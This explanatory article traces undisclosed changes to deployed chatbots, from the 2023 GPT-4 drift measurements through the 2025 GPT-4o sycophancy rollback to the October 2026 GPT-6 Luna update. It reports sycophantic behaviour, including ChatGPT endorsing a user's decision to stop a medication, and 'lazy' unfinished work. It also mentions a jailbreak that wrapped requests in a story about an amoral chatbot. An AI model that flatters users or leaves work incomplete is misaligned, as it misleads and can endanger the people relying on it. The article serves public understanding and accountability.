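# Changes to AI chatbots that published prompts and changelogs do not record

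## What shapes a chatbot's reply, and which parts are published

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok combines a large language model, a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, with a good deal of other software. The company that runs the chatbot is its provider (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, xAI for Grok). Most people use a provider's app or website, where the provider decides nearly everything that surrounds the model. Software developers mostly use the API, an interface through which their own programs send text to a model they choose and get text back.

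A chatbot's behavior can change while the displayed model name stays the same. The provider may have retrained the model, rewritten the instructions given to it before each conversation, tightened a safety filter, or put some users into a trial. Providers publish partial records of this: the text of some instructions, changelogs (dated lists of product changes), and dated model versions that they promise not to alter. A silent change is a change in a deployed system's behavior that does not appear in any of these records when it happens.

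People have suspected silent changes to chatbots almost since the products launched. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) noted in June 2023 that OpenAI had answered weeks of complaints about declining quality by saying that its API models were static. He added that this answer did not cover ChatGPT, which most of the public used.

### From the user's message to the reply

Suppose a subscriber, partway through a long conversation, asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The steps below are in a simplified order, since products differ and some steps run at the same time.

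Before the model processes a user's message, the provider may have placed her account in an A/B experiment, which shows different versions of a product to different users so the provider can compare results. Her version can differ from other users' versions in any of the parts described below.

A router then decides which model answers the message, and it can override the user's own choice. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to its models, the router was redirecting conversations that showed signs of acute distress even when the user had selected certain models.

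Next, software assembles the text that the model will read. It opens with the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions on tone and subjects to avoid, today's date and so on. Tool definitions list the tools the model may call, such as web search, and explain how to call them. Users can change this part without thinking of it as an edit, because turning on a feature adds text. Anthropic lists web search among the features that Claude users can turn on and off. The software also adds memory, which is stored information about the user. If a user mentioned kidney trouble last month, the model may now read a line about it.

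The model also receives the conversation so far, or as much of it as the software has kept. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Providers measure this limit in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. When a conversation grows too long, the software drops or summarizes the older part, so the model may lose the name of a medicine she mentioned two hundred messages ago. The provider can also insert instructions after the conversation has begun, such as a reminder to be careful with medical questions, and she usually won't see them.

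The model processes all of this text using its weights, the numbers set during training. New training produces new weights, which a provider can deploy under the old model name. For each position in the reply, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and sampling settings determine how the software picks one. One of these settings, temperature, divides the model's raw scores before the software turns them into probabilities, so the software picks unlikely tokens more often when the temperature is high. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model generates before its answer.

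Last, a classifier may score the exchange for risk. A classifier is either a separate model or a small detector that monitors the main model's internal activity. It can block the reply or send the question to a second, usually less capable, model. Some classifiers check the user's message before the main model answers.

After reading one of Anthropic's prompts, Breunig (2025) concluded in *Claude's system prompt* that the model is only one part of a chatbot and that companies are still learning how to manage the rest.

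| Part | Who sets it | Can it differ between users? | Published record that would show a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment assignment | Provider | Yes, by design | None as a rule; OpenAI's release notes mention "ongoing experiments" in general terms |
| Router | Provider; the user in part, by choosing a model | Yes, by plan and by message | Changelog, for large changes |
| System prompt | Provider | Yes, by app, model and features in use | Anthropic's and xAI's published prompts, in part; for ChatGPT, at most a changelog entry |
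| Tool definitions | Provider; the user switches some tools on or off | Yes | Changelog, for new tools; Anthropic does not publish the full text for its chat apps |
| Memory | Provider's software, with material from the user | Always | Changelog, for changes to the feature; none for what it stores |
| Retained conversation | User and model write it; the provider decides how much to keep | Always | Changelog at most |
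| Inserted instructions | Provider | Yes, by what the conversation contains | None as a rule |
| Weights | Provider | Yes, by plan and during gradual rollouts | A new dated name in the API; in the app, a changelog entry if the provider writes one |
| Reasoning effort | Provider sets the default; many paying users can pick a level | Yes | Changelog, sometimes weeks late |
| Sampling settings | Provider in the app; often the developer in the API | Possibly, and the user could not tell | None for the app |
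| Output classifier | Provider | Possibly, for example by type of account | Changelog or launch document, for large changes |

### What the published records cover

Anthropic began publishing system prompts on 26 August 2024. Willison (2024) reported at the time, in *Anthropic Release Notes*, that the first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt was dated 12 July 2024, which is why some later accounts put the start of the archive in July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* (2024) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's Alex Albert, who promised that the company would log changes to the default prompts on its website and mobile apps. He added that the prompts do not affect the API.

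This archive documents the changes it covers very well. Anthropic lists two prompts for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, one from 15 October 2025 and one from 18 January 2026, and anyone can compare them line by line. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, did this for a larger model, Claude Fable 5.1, and found a long new section against reproducing lyrics or drawing known cartoon characters. If the model suddenly refused to draw a blue hedgehog, a user could trace the refusal to a published sentence.

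But the archive leaves out a lot of prompt text. According to its index page, Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Willison also found text outside the core prompt. Rules for a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation had disappeared from the published text, but Fable 5.1 still reproduced them when he asked. Its reply attributed them to blocks that the software adds for whichever features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence alone, since models can make up such accounts, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's own description and with tool prompts that had leaked a year earlier. Willison (2025) went through those leaked prompts in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* because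 Anthropic had not published them. The archive also omits the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for programming and office work.

The archive can show that one version of the prompt changed on a given day, but not whether the version used in a particular person's chat changed that day.

In April 2026 Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major laboratory that publishes its chat prompts, but xAI publishes its prompts too. After someone at xAI made an unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, the company promised to put its prompts on GitHub, a code-hosting site, so that the public could comment on every change (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dates xAI's statement to 16 May and confirms that the company then published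 the prompts. The public collection covers both the Grok assistant and the Grok account that replies to posts on X. But in July 2025 Willison pointed out that a line xAI itself had blamed for offensive replies was missing from the published history, and that xAI was updating the collection by hand.

OpenAI publishes no comparable archive for ChatGPT. Its changelogs mostly describe the intended effect of a change. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI reported updating the "personality system prompt" of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational, but did not publish the old or new wording. An entry of 28 May 2026 announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept its name, had become easier to read and used fewer bullet points. Users can learn from such entries roughly what OpenAI intended, but they learn which part of the system it changed only if the entry mentions it. Anthropic's *Release Notes* have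 separate lists for the API, the Claude apps and the system prompts.

The API offers a stronger record through snapshots, which are dated model versions that the provider says it will not change. A developer who requests a snapshot by its full name should keep getting the same weights. OpenAI's API documentation warns that the same messages may work differently after a move from gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so the date in the name serves as notice of a change. Willison recorded in *Anthropic release notes* that Anthropic said the same about its dated names. An alias, by contrast, is a name that the provider can point at different weights over time. In the 6 August 2026 entry of its API *Changelog*, OpenAI points the alias "chat-latest" at the newest model in ChatGPT and advises developers to build finished products on GPT-5.6 Sol instead.

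People using the app do not get this protection. When o4-mini came out in April 2025, it replaced o3-mini in ChatGPT, but developers could still use either model. A Hacker News commenter who works at OpenAI, tedsanders, explained that removing o3-mini for developers too would have risked breaking their products without warning.

### What OpenAI logs, according to its staff

Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, has for some time been the person who answers such suspicions on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. In June 2025 he assured readers that a changed API model would always get a new name, and he named the alias chatgpt-4o-latest as an exception (recorded in Willison, 2025).

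In early February 2026, a user in davidbarker's thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster* complained that ChatGPT had got worse a week or two after GPT-5.2 came out, and guessed that OpenAI had quietly lowered the reasoning effort. Sanders replied that OpenAI keeps the behavior of API models constant and that outsiders could easily catch it cheating by running tests. Another user objected that the complaint was about ChatGPT, while Sanders had answered about the API. The objection was fair, because OpenAI had shortened ChatGPT's default thinking time on 10 January and did not put this in its release notes until 4 February.

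The same week, a commenter writing on OpenAI's behalf, very probably Sanders again, gave a fuller statement on Hacker News. The commenter wrote that OpenAI does not change a model's weights or behavior in the API over time, either by hour of the day or in the months after release. The stated exceptions were bugs, outages, aliases that are known to move, and some numerical noise. (Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can vary with the hardware and with how many requests a machine handles together.) The commenter added that heavy load might slow a reply.

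The commenter promised much less for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In these products, OpenAI might change a tool, update the system prompt, adjust the default thinking time or run an A/B test. The commenter said the company tries to be open about this in its changelogs, but "not every small change gets logged here". The commenter did deny that OpenAI cuts quality at busy hours or deliberately makes models dumber after launch.

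There is little reason to doubt the part of the forum comment about ChatGPT, because it runs against OpenAI's interest and the late entry on thinking time supports it. Anyone with an account can test the part about the API. But the comment is not a binding policy, and the word "small" is vague. OpenAI decides what counts as small, and it acknowledges in *What to expect when models change*, a help page for ChatGPT users, that even subtle differences in how a model responds may affect people's work. After an update to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, an OpenAI employee explained in a later Hacker News comment that the company saves new names for big changes because a new name for every little revision would exhaust people.

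### Deliberate, accidental and merely perceived changes

The release note of 4 February 2026 covers both a deliberate change and an accidental one. OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. The same update unintentionally lowered the Extended setting, which OpenAI restored more than three weeks later. The effect would have looked much the same to users of all three settings, with shorter thinking under an unchanged model name and no notice.

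A provider could log a deliberate change the same day, but it cannot log a bug it has not found, so the most that users can ask for is quick detection and an honest account afterwards. Sometimes they get both. A day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that a broken router had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

A chatbot's replies can get worse, or seem to, when the provider has changed nothing. Sampling involves chance, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. Long conversations tend to go worse than short ones. People also bring harder problems to a tool once they trust it, and the novelty wears off. In *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, a Hacker News thread of September 2026, some users found the model slow, while another said it was working better than ever for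 him. He had noticed a decline once before and traced it to two contradictory instruction files on his own computer.

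## 2023: the first measurements of change behind one model name

Users who suspect a chatbot has got worse are usually comparing its current answers with their memory of better ones. A fair test requires asking the system the same questions on two dates and keeping both sets of answers. Before ChatGPT launched, researchers at Stanford University were already using this method to test commercial services with narrower tasks, such as recognizing speech or judging whether a review was favorable.

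For *Did the Model Change?* (2021), Chen, Cai and colleagues ran twelve standard datasets through services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others in spring 2020 and again a year later. They tested each dataset on three services, and accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 pairings. The data had stayed the same, so the services must have changed. The accuracy of IBM's speech service on recordings of spoken digits fell by 7 points, largely because it had begun to mistake "four" for "five".

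A single accuracy figure would not have shown which mistakes changed, so the researchers compared confusion matrices, tables that give, for each correct answer, how often the service returned each possible answer. Subtracting the old table from the new one shows which mistakes became more common. An update can fix some errors and introduce others. For example, a service that sorts reviews might gain 2 percentage points of accuracy because the share of all reviews that are negative and mislabeled falls by 3 points, while the share that are positive and mislabeled rises by 1. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up dataset of about 1.76 million predictions, records that IBM's accuracy on one set of spoken digits rose by 4 points between 2020 and 2021, yet more than 20% of its individual answers changed.

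### GPT-4 in March and June

In 2023 OpenAI made it easy to apply the same method to a chatbot's model. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published on 13 June, introduced a new version of GPT-4 and announced that the API name "gpt-4" would switch to it on 27 June. Developers could still use the original March version by requesting "gpt-4-0314", so for a while anyone with API access could question both.

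Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, did so with GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5. Their first version appeared in July 2023 and covered four kinds of task. A revision in October covered seven and changed the most controversial test. These are some of the revised figures:

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
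| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" step by step, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Same code with the surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

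The code test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and the site's automatic judge ran each answer. For the sensitive questions, the researchers wrote 100 requests that a model is not supposed to fulfil and read every reply themselves. The jailbreak prompt put each request inside a story about an amoral chatbot. GPT-4's refusals also became much shorter, going from a paragraph of explanation in March to mostly just an apology in June. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer.

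A difference between two dates means little unless the researcher knows how much the model varies on a single date. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. When asked the same questions twice, the March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version 7.0%, so chance accounts for only a small part of that 27%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats this repeat run as the closest published counterpart to its own check for false alarms. It also points out that the 2023 study, like later ones, never stated how small a change its measurement could detect.

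OpenAI announced the API's switch from the March version of GPT-4 to the June version two weeks in advance. But it used the announcement mostly to promote a feature for connecting GPT-4 to other software, and did not warn developers in it that the new version would wrap its code in extra text or stop showing its reasoning on math problems.

### Why the prime-number result misled people

In the July version of the paper, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, it got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June. Many people who already believed GPT-4 had declined took this as proof.

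In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. A model that always answered yes would get full marks without doing any arithmetic. If it switched to always answering no, its score would drop to zero, although it had never been able to tell primes from other numbers.

To find out whether that had happened, Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 classified nearly all of them as prime, and the June version classified nearly all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed, perhaps because one version's later training happened to include more questions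 about primes and another's included more about composites.

They also read the replies. In one, the March GPT-4 listed every divisor it would need to try for 19,997, then said that none of them worked and answered "prime" without carrying out any of the divisions.

The October revision of the paper cites this objection and adds 500 composites drawn at random. GPT-4's score still falls, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the new figures support much of what Narayanan and Kapoor argued. In June the model answered "composite" for almost 99% of the numbers, which scores about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The March score, combined with the earlier 97.6% on primes, implies that the March version recognized about 70% of the composites. Most composites are easy to recognize, and someone who called a number composite only if it was even or ended in 5 would also score about 84%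 on such a test.

This helps reconcile the two tests, because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded all the easy composites (those with a factor below 30), but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a crude rule. "Equally bad" is still too strong, because the March version could separate primes from easy composites and the June version, given the same prompt, did not.

The examples in the revised paper's appendix also leave some doubt about the March version's reasoning. In a second attempt to test whether 19,997 is prime, it wrote out a quotient for each divisor, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor said would count as clear evidence of reasoning. But when it tested 4,323, it reported that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder", though there is none, and then called the number prime.

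### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do under some prompt, are different from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. In their account, models acquire capabilities during pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which companies do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, shapes behavior and can bring out or suppress a capability, and companies do it regularly. An updated model should therefore keep most of its capabilities while its behavior varies a good deal.

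In the code test, the June version was better at programming than the March version but worse at following the instruction to return only code. It placed formatting marks around its programs, probably so that they would display neatly in a chat window. The judge could not run programs with those marks in them, and the score fell to 10%. Once the researchers stripped the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, against 52% in March.

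Counting happy numbers is a harder case. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Without a request to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June. With the request, the March version scored 83.6%, but the June version's score barely changed, and it usually answered that the range contained exactly one happy number. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed, on the prime-number questions, that the June version tended to answer only yes or no despite the request.

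Perhaps another wording would have got the June version to work through the steps. The two critics did not test this in their reply, so their claim that the capability survived rests more on how companies train models than on measurement. The missing test hardly matters for primes, since there was little capability to lose, but it leaves open whether the capability survived for happy numbers.

The finding described in the paper's title still holds. OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "gpt-4", and the replacement behaved very differently on ordinary prompts. The share of opinion survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Its compliance with a request to put a yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, apparently because it now capitalized the word. A person would hardly notice the capital letter, but a program that looks for the exact text would fail. Narayanan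 and Kapoor accepted that such shifts can break products, and wrote that a frustrated user gets little comfort from hearing that the old capability still exists under some other prompt.

The results don't show that GPT-4 got worse overall. Its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on a test that had it look up facts in Wikipedia through another program, partly because the March version had failed to use the format that the program required. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether either model was improving or declining in general. Zaharia confirmed to the critics that he and his co-authors were not suggesting that OpenAI had cut quality to save money, a popular theory that summer.

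About a day after the paper became news, OpenAI added a note to its June announcement. The company acknowledged that a new version might do worse on some tasks even if it improved on most measures, and it extended access to the March snapshots by at least nine months. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

The study compared API snapshots, which may not have matched what ChatGPT was running, and it could not detect changes that occurred between those snapshots. *ChatLog* (2023), a parallel project by Tu and colleagues, instead tested ChatGPT at daily and monthly intervals with questions from 21 language benchmarks. Later detection methods build on both approaches.

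### The "lazy" GPT-4 of December 2023

The next wave of complaints began in November 2023, when users reported that GPT-4 had become lazy. No measurement accompanied these reports. Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting 'lazy'* quotes one user who said that it now balked at converting a file because of its length. Others received incomplete code. OpenAI had introduced a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, that month.

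On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X: "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It added that model behavior can be unpredictable, and one user asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it. Search Engine Roundtable recorded OpenAI's clarification that it did not mean the model had "somehow changed itself". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, the company said that only some prompts might be affected and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice. It also described training as more like craft work than an industrial process, since two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities and refusal habits.

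If OpenAI's statement was accurate, new weights after 11 November cannot explain the complaints, but several other causes would have produced the same posts on X. The 11 November version may have been lazier from the start, and users may have taken a few weeks to notice. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT's system prompt or tools, which a statement about "the model" might not cover. Or users may have been giving it longer jobs and noticing more of its shortcuts after reading about laziness.

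Some people proposed that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. This was somewhat plausible because a system prompt can contain the current date. Rob Lynch, whose post Willison preserved, tested the idea through the API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo one coding task under two system prompts, one dated May and the other December, and collected 477 replies to each. The December replies were about 5% shorter on average, a difference that was highly statistically significant in his test. The AI researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce the result, even with a sample of 240, as Science Times (2023) reported. An effect as large as Lynch's should usually have shown up in a sample of that size, so little evidence remains for the winter theory.

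Zou told CIO Dive that the laziness users complained about resembled the unintended changes his group had measured. The resemblance is plausible, but the complaints, unlike the earlier study, did not come with a fixed set of prompts and saved answers from before the suspected change. Without these, even thousands of accurate reports that a model leaves work unfinished cannot show that it used to finish the same work.

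OpenAI treated the laziness as a real fault. Its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), published on 25 January, announced a revised GPT-4 Turbo preview that OpenAI said was meant to reduce "laziness" and would complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly. In early February, Altman said the problem had eased, as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*. The fix confirms that GPT-4 Turbo often left tasks unfinished, but it doesn't show when the problem began. CIO Dive noted that OpenAI also gave developers an alias for the GPT-4 Turbo previews in the January release.

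## From 2024: new weights under an unchanged model name

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. Each was a weight refresh, meaning that the provider trained new weights and deployed them under the existing model name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public account of how a provider does this. The company published it a few days after withdrawing an update that had caused ChatGPT to flatter its users.

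### How a provider replaces the weights

OpenAI's developers fine-tune the pre-trained model on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The balance between the signals shapes how the finished model behaves.

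An update often includes many small changes to this process, which OpenAI tests separately before combining them in a single candidate model. Because the process starts from the pre-trained model, an update may redo all of the later training instead of slightly adjusting the weights already in use. That would help explain why an update meant to improve one behavior can disrupt others.

The candidate then has to pass a review. In offline evaluations, OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of questions on topics such as math, coding and chat. Staff who know the intended behavior well also talk to the candidate, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch, although in early 2025 OpenAI used the ones for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between paired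 replies and how much they use the product.

If the results look good, OpenAI points the model's name at the new weights. It can switch a few users first and then everyone, and it can undo the switch by pointing the name back at the old weights.

Developers can avoid the switch by using a dated snapshot, if the provider offers one. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 two API names, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 for the snapshot and claude-haiku-4-5 for the alias. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) lists two of OpenAI's newer names, gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna. Neither contains a date, so developers have to check OpenAI's documentation to learn whether the weights behind them can change.

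OpenAI sometimes updates an alias before it releases a dated snapshot. On 27 March 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and in the API under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. It planned to bring the improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks". Developers using a dated version could study the new behavior before deciding whether to switch, but people using the app got it automatically.

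### August 2024: an update that OpenAI could not describe

On Monday 12 August 2024, ChatGPT's account on X announced that a new GPT-4o model had been in ChatGPT "since last week". OpenAI had told nobody at the time, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a surprise update*, so the change went unannounced for several days.

It is unclear whether many users noticed the change before the announcement. Digital Trends' *There’s something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) collected posts from people who found GPT-4o subtly better or thought it had begun to reason in several steps, but it doesn't show that they suspected anything beforehand. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had added a new reasoning process and suggested that the wording of one user's prompt might have caused the behavior he saw.

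The release note opened with a joke, "Bug fixes and performance improvements". OpenAI then said that experiments and comments showed users tended to prefer the new version. It would have liked to say exactly how the replies differed, but said that measuring and describing such differences in detail was "an ongoing area of research in itself".

If a company shows people replies from two models and asks which they like better, it learns which model they prefer but very little about why. To say what changed, someone has to decide what to count, such as length, warnings or bullet points, and then count it in both versions. OpenAI could do some of this a few months later. In its note of 29 January 2025, it told users that GPT-4o now used more emoji, and in its note of 27 March it reported early testers' impression that the model used fewer.

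The difficulty of describing the new model did not justify failing to announce it. OpenAI knew the date it replaced the weights, and a one-line changelog entry that day would have let users compare their saved chats from before and after.

### April 2025: the sycophancy update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did get a release note. In an entry dated 25 April, OpenAI mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model more proactive.

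Users instead got a model that agreed with nearly everything they said. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model pursuing human approval above all else. OpenAI acknowledged that the new version validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had backed a decision to stop taking a medication (Infobae, 2026). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

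In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Its second explanation, on 2 May, traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data, adjustments related to memory, and an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen some cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse.

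Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way, as an example with made-up numbers shows (OpenAI published none). Suppose a user announces that he is going to stop taking his medication. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs-up signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.70 to 0.66, but if it counts for less than 75%, the flattering reply wins. One team's change might lower the share from 80% to 78%, and its test would show the honest reply still ahead. Two more changes of that size would lower the share to 74%, and training would start to favor flattery on that question.

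OpenAI has explained why its review missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' concerns against the good results, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

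OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the A/B test results were unlikely to contradict the reward signal. Later research suggests that asking users about their preferences differently would not have helped much. A Stanford study of 11 models, published in *Science* in March 2026, found that the models sided with people describing personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. According to Tom's Guide, the study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering replies and became more certain that they were right.

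OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared a better fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because a sudden switch could have caused new faults. Free users got the old model back first, and Altman expected to finish with paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Within about five days, many people had used three versions of ChatGPT called GPT-4o, or four if we count the restored model separately, with whatever system prompt OpenAI then gave it.

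OpenAI said it had not announced the update more prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle, and admitted that the release note had said too little. It promised to tell users about all updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to include known limitations, as it does for major launches. It also promised to treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B test results are good, and to let volunteers try some models early.

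### How OpenAI kept its promise

The first test of OpenAI's promise about announcements came within weeks. On 6 June 2025, the company reported that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini deployed less than a week before. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's replies, but OpenAI's automatic monitoring detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI did not keep its promise in this case, since its model release notes record the withdrawal but have no entry for the deployment. It did keep the promise on 7 June, when it announced an update to ChatGPT's voice mode and warned that the new version might sometimes vary in pitch or produce sounds resembling advertisements or background music.

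On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then the default model for most chats, to help it recognize and support users in distress. The company announced the update and its purpose the same day but did not publish detailed results until 27 October, in *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is the technical report on safety that OpenAI publishes with a model.) OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for such conversations.

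By 2026 the notes were more specific about style. On 16 March OpenAI told users that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", a change that anyone could quickly check. The 28 May note on GPT-5.5 Instant was vaguer. In it, OpenAI promised responses that were easier to read, with fewer bullet points, better pacing in practical help and a more natural manner in everyday conversation. OpenAI also announced that canvas, a side panel for editing documents and code, would no longer work with the model.

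OpenAI did not say whether the May update involved new weights. It probably did, because the company also applied the update in the API, where ChatGPT's system prompt does not apply. The note gave no measurements and listed no limitations apart from the loss of canvas. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had found nothing that got worse or had decided not to report what did.

By the summer, one model name could refer to different weights on the same day. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, it left older versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna running in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer office tasks. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, labels the versions "July" and "August". A subscriber who asked GPT-5.6 Sol the same question in ordinary chat and in Work could get different answers because the models were different.

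### October 2026: GPT-6 Luna gets shorter and less accurate

OpenAI repeated the arrangement with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which appeared in Work, Codex and the API in September 2026. Versions for ordinary chats followed in early October, with their own system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to *ChatGPT*, an article on the German site iphone-ticker, OpenAI had optimized the chat versions for everyday conversation and left Work and Codex unchanged.

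On 29 October, three weeks after giving free users Luna, OpenAI replaced it again. The company promised in its release notes that replies would be more concise and use less "excessively flattering" language (wording translated back into English from the French edition of Tom's Guide). The new version went to Free and Go users and to people using ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only after using up their allowance of GPT-6 messages.

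OpenAI had reason to address ChatGPT's flattery that autumn. On 14 October Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, had sued the company, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily accommodating so that people, including minors, would keep using it.

What makes this refresh unusual is that OpenAI reported the same day what had got worse. The report is an addendum to Luna's system card, and the company's index of safety documents, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, lists it as the "October 29, 2026 Update". As Infobae reported from the addendum, the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six measures that OpenAI used. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. The health scores fell as well:

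| Measure, as reported by Infobae | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length of reply, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The largest fall was on HealthBench Hard, the more difficult version of OpenAI's set of health questions, where the score dropped by 4.4 points, or about a sixth. Replies were also 12% shorter, which might account for some of the loss because it leaves less room for useful warnings. Length probably isn't the only cause, since the main HealthBench score fell by 2.2 points even after OpenAI adjusted it for length.

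For MentalHealthBench, which covers mental health situations, OpenAI gave a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's error was similar, the drop of 3.05 points is a little over twice the standard error of the difference and is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could much more easily explain the drop of 0.8 points on HealthBench Professional. A single run can also give wrong scores because of a setup mistake. In September 2026 OpenAI had to correct the HealthBench figures in GPT-6 Astra's system card for this reason.

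The addendum shows the factual error rates only in a chart, without figures in the text, so readers can see the direction of the change but can only estimate its size. Mixed, a site that covers AI, pointed out that the release note gave no sample conversations or comparisons to show that the update had achieved its aim of reducing flattery.

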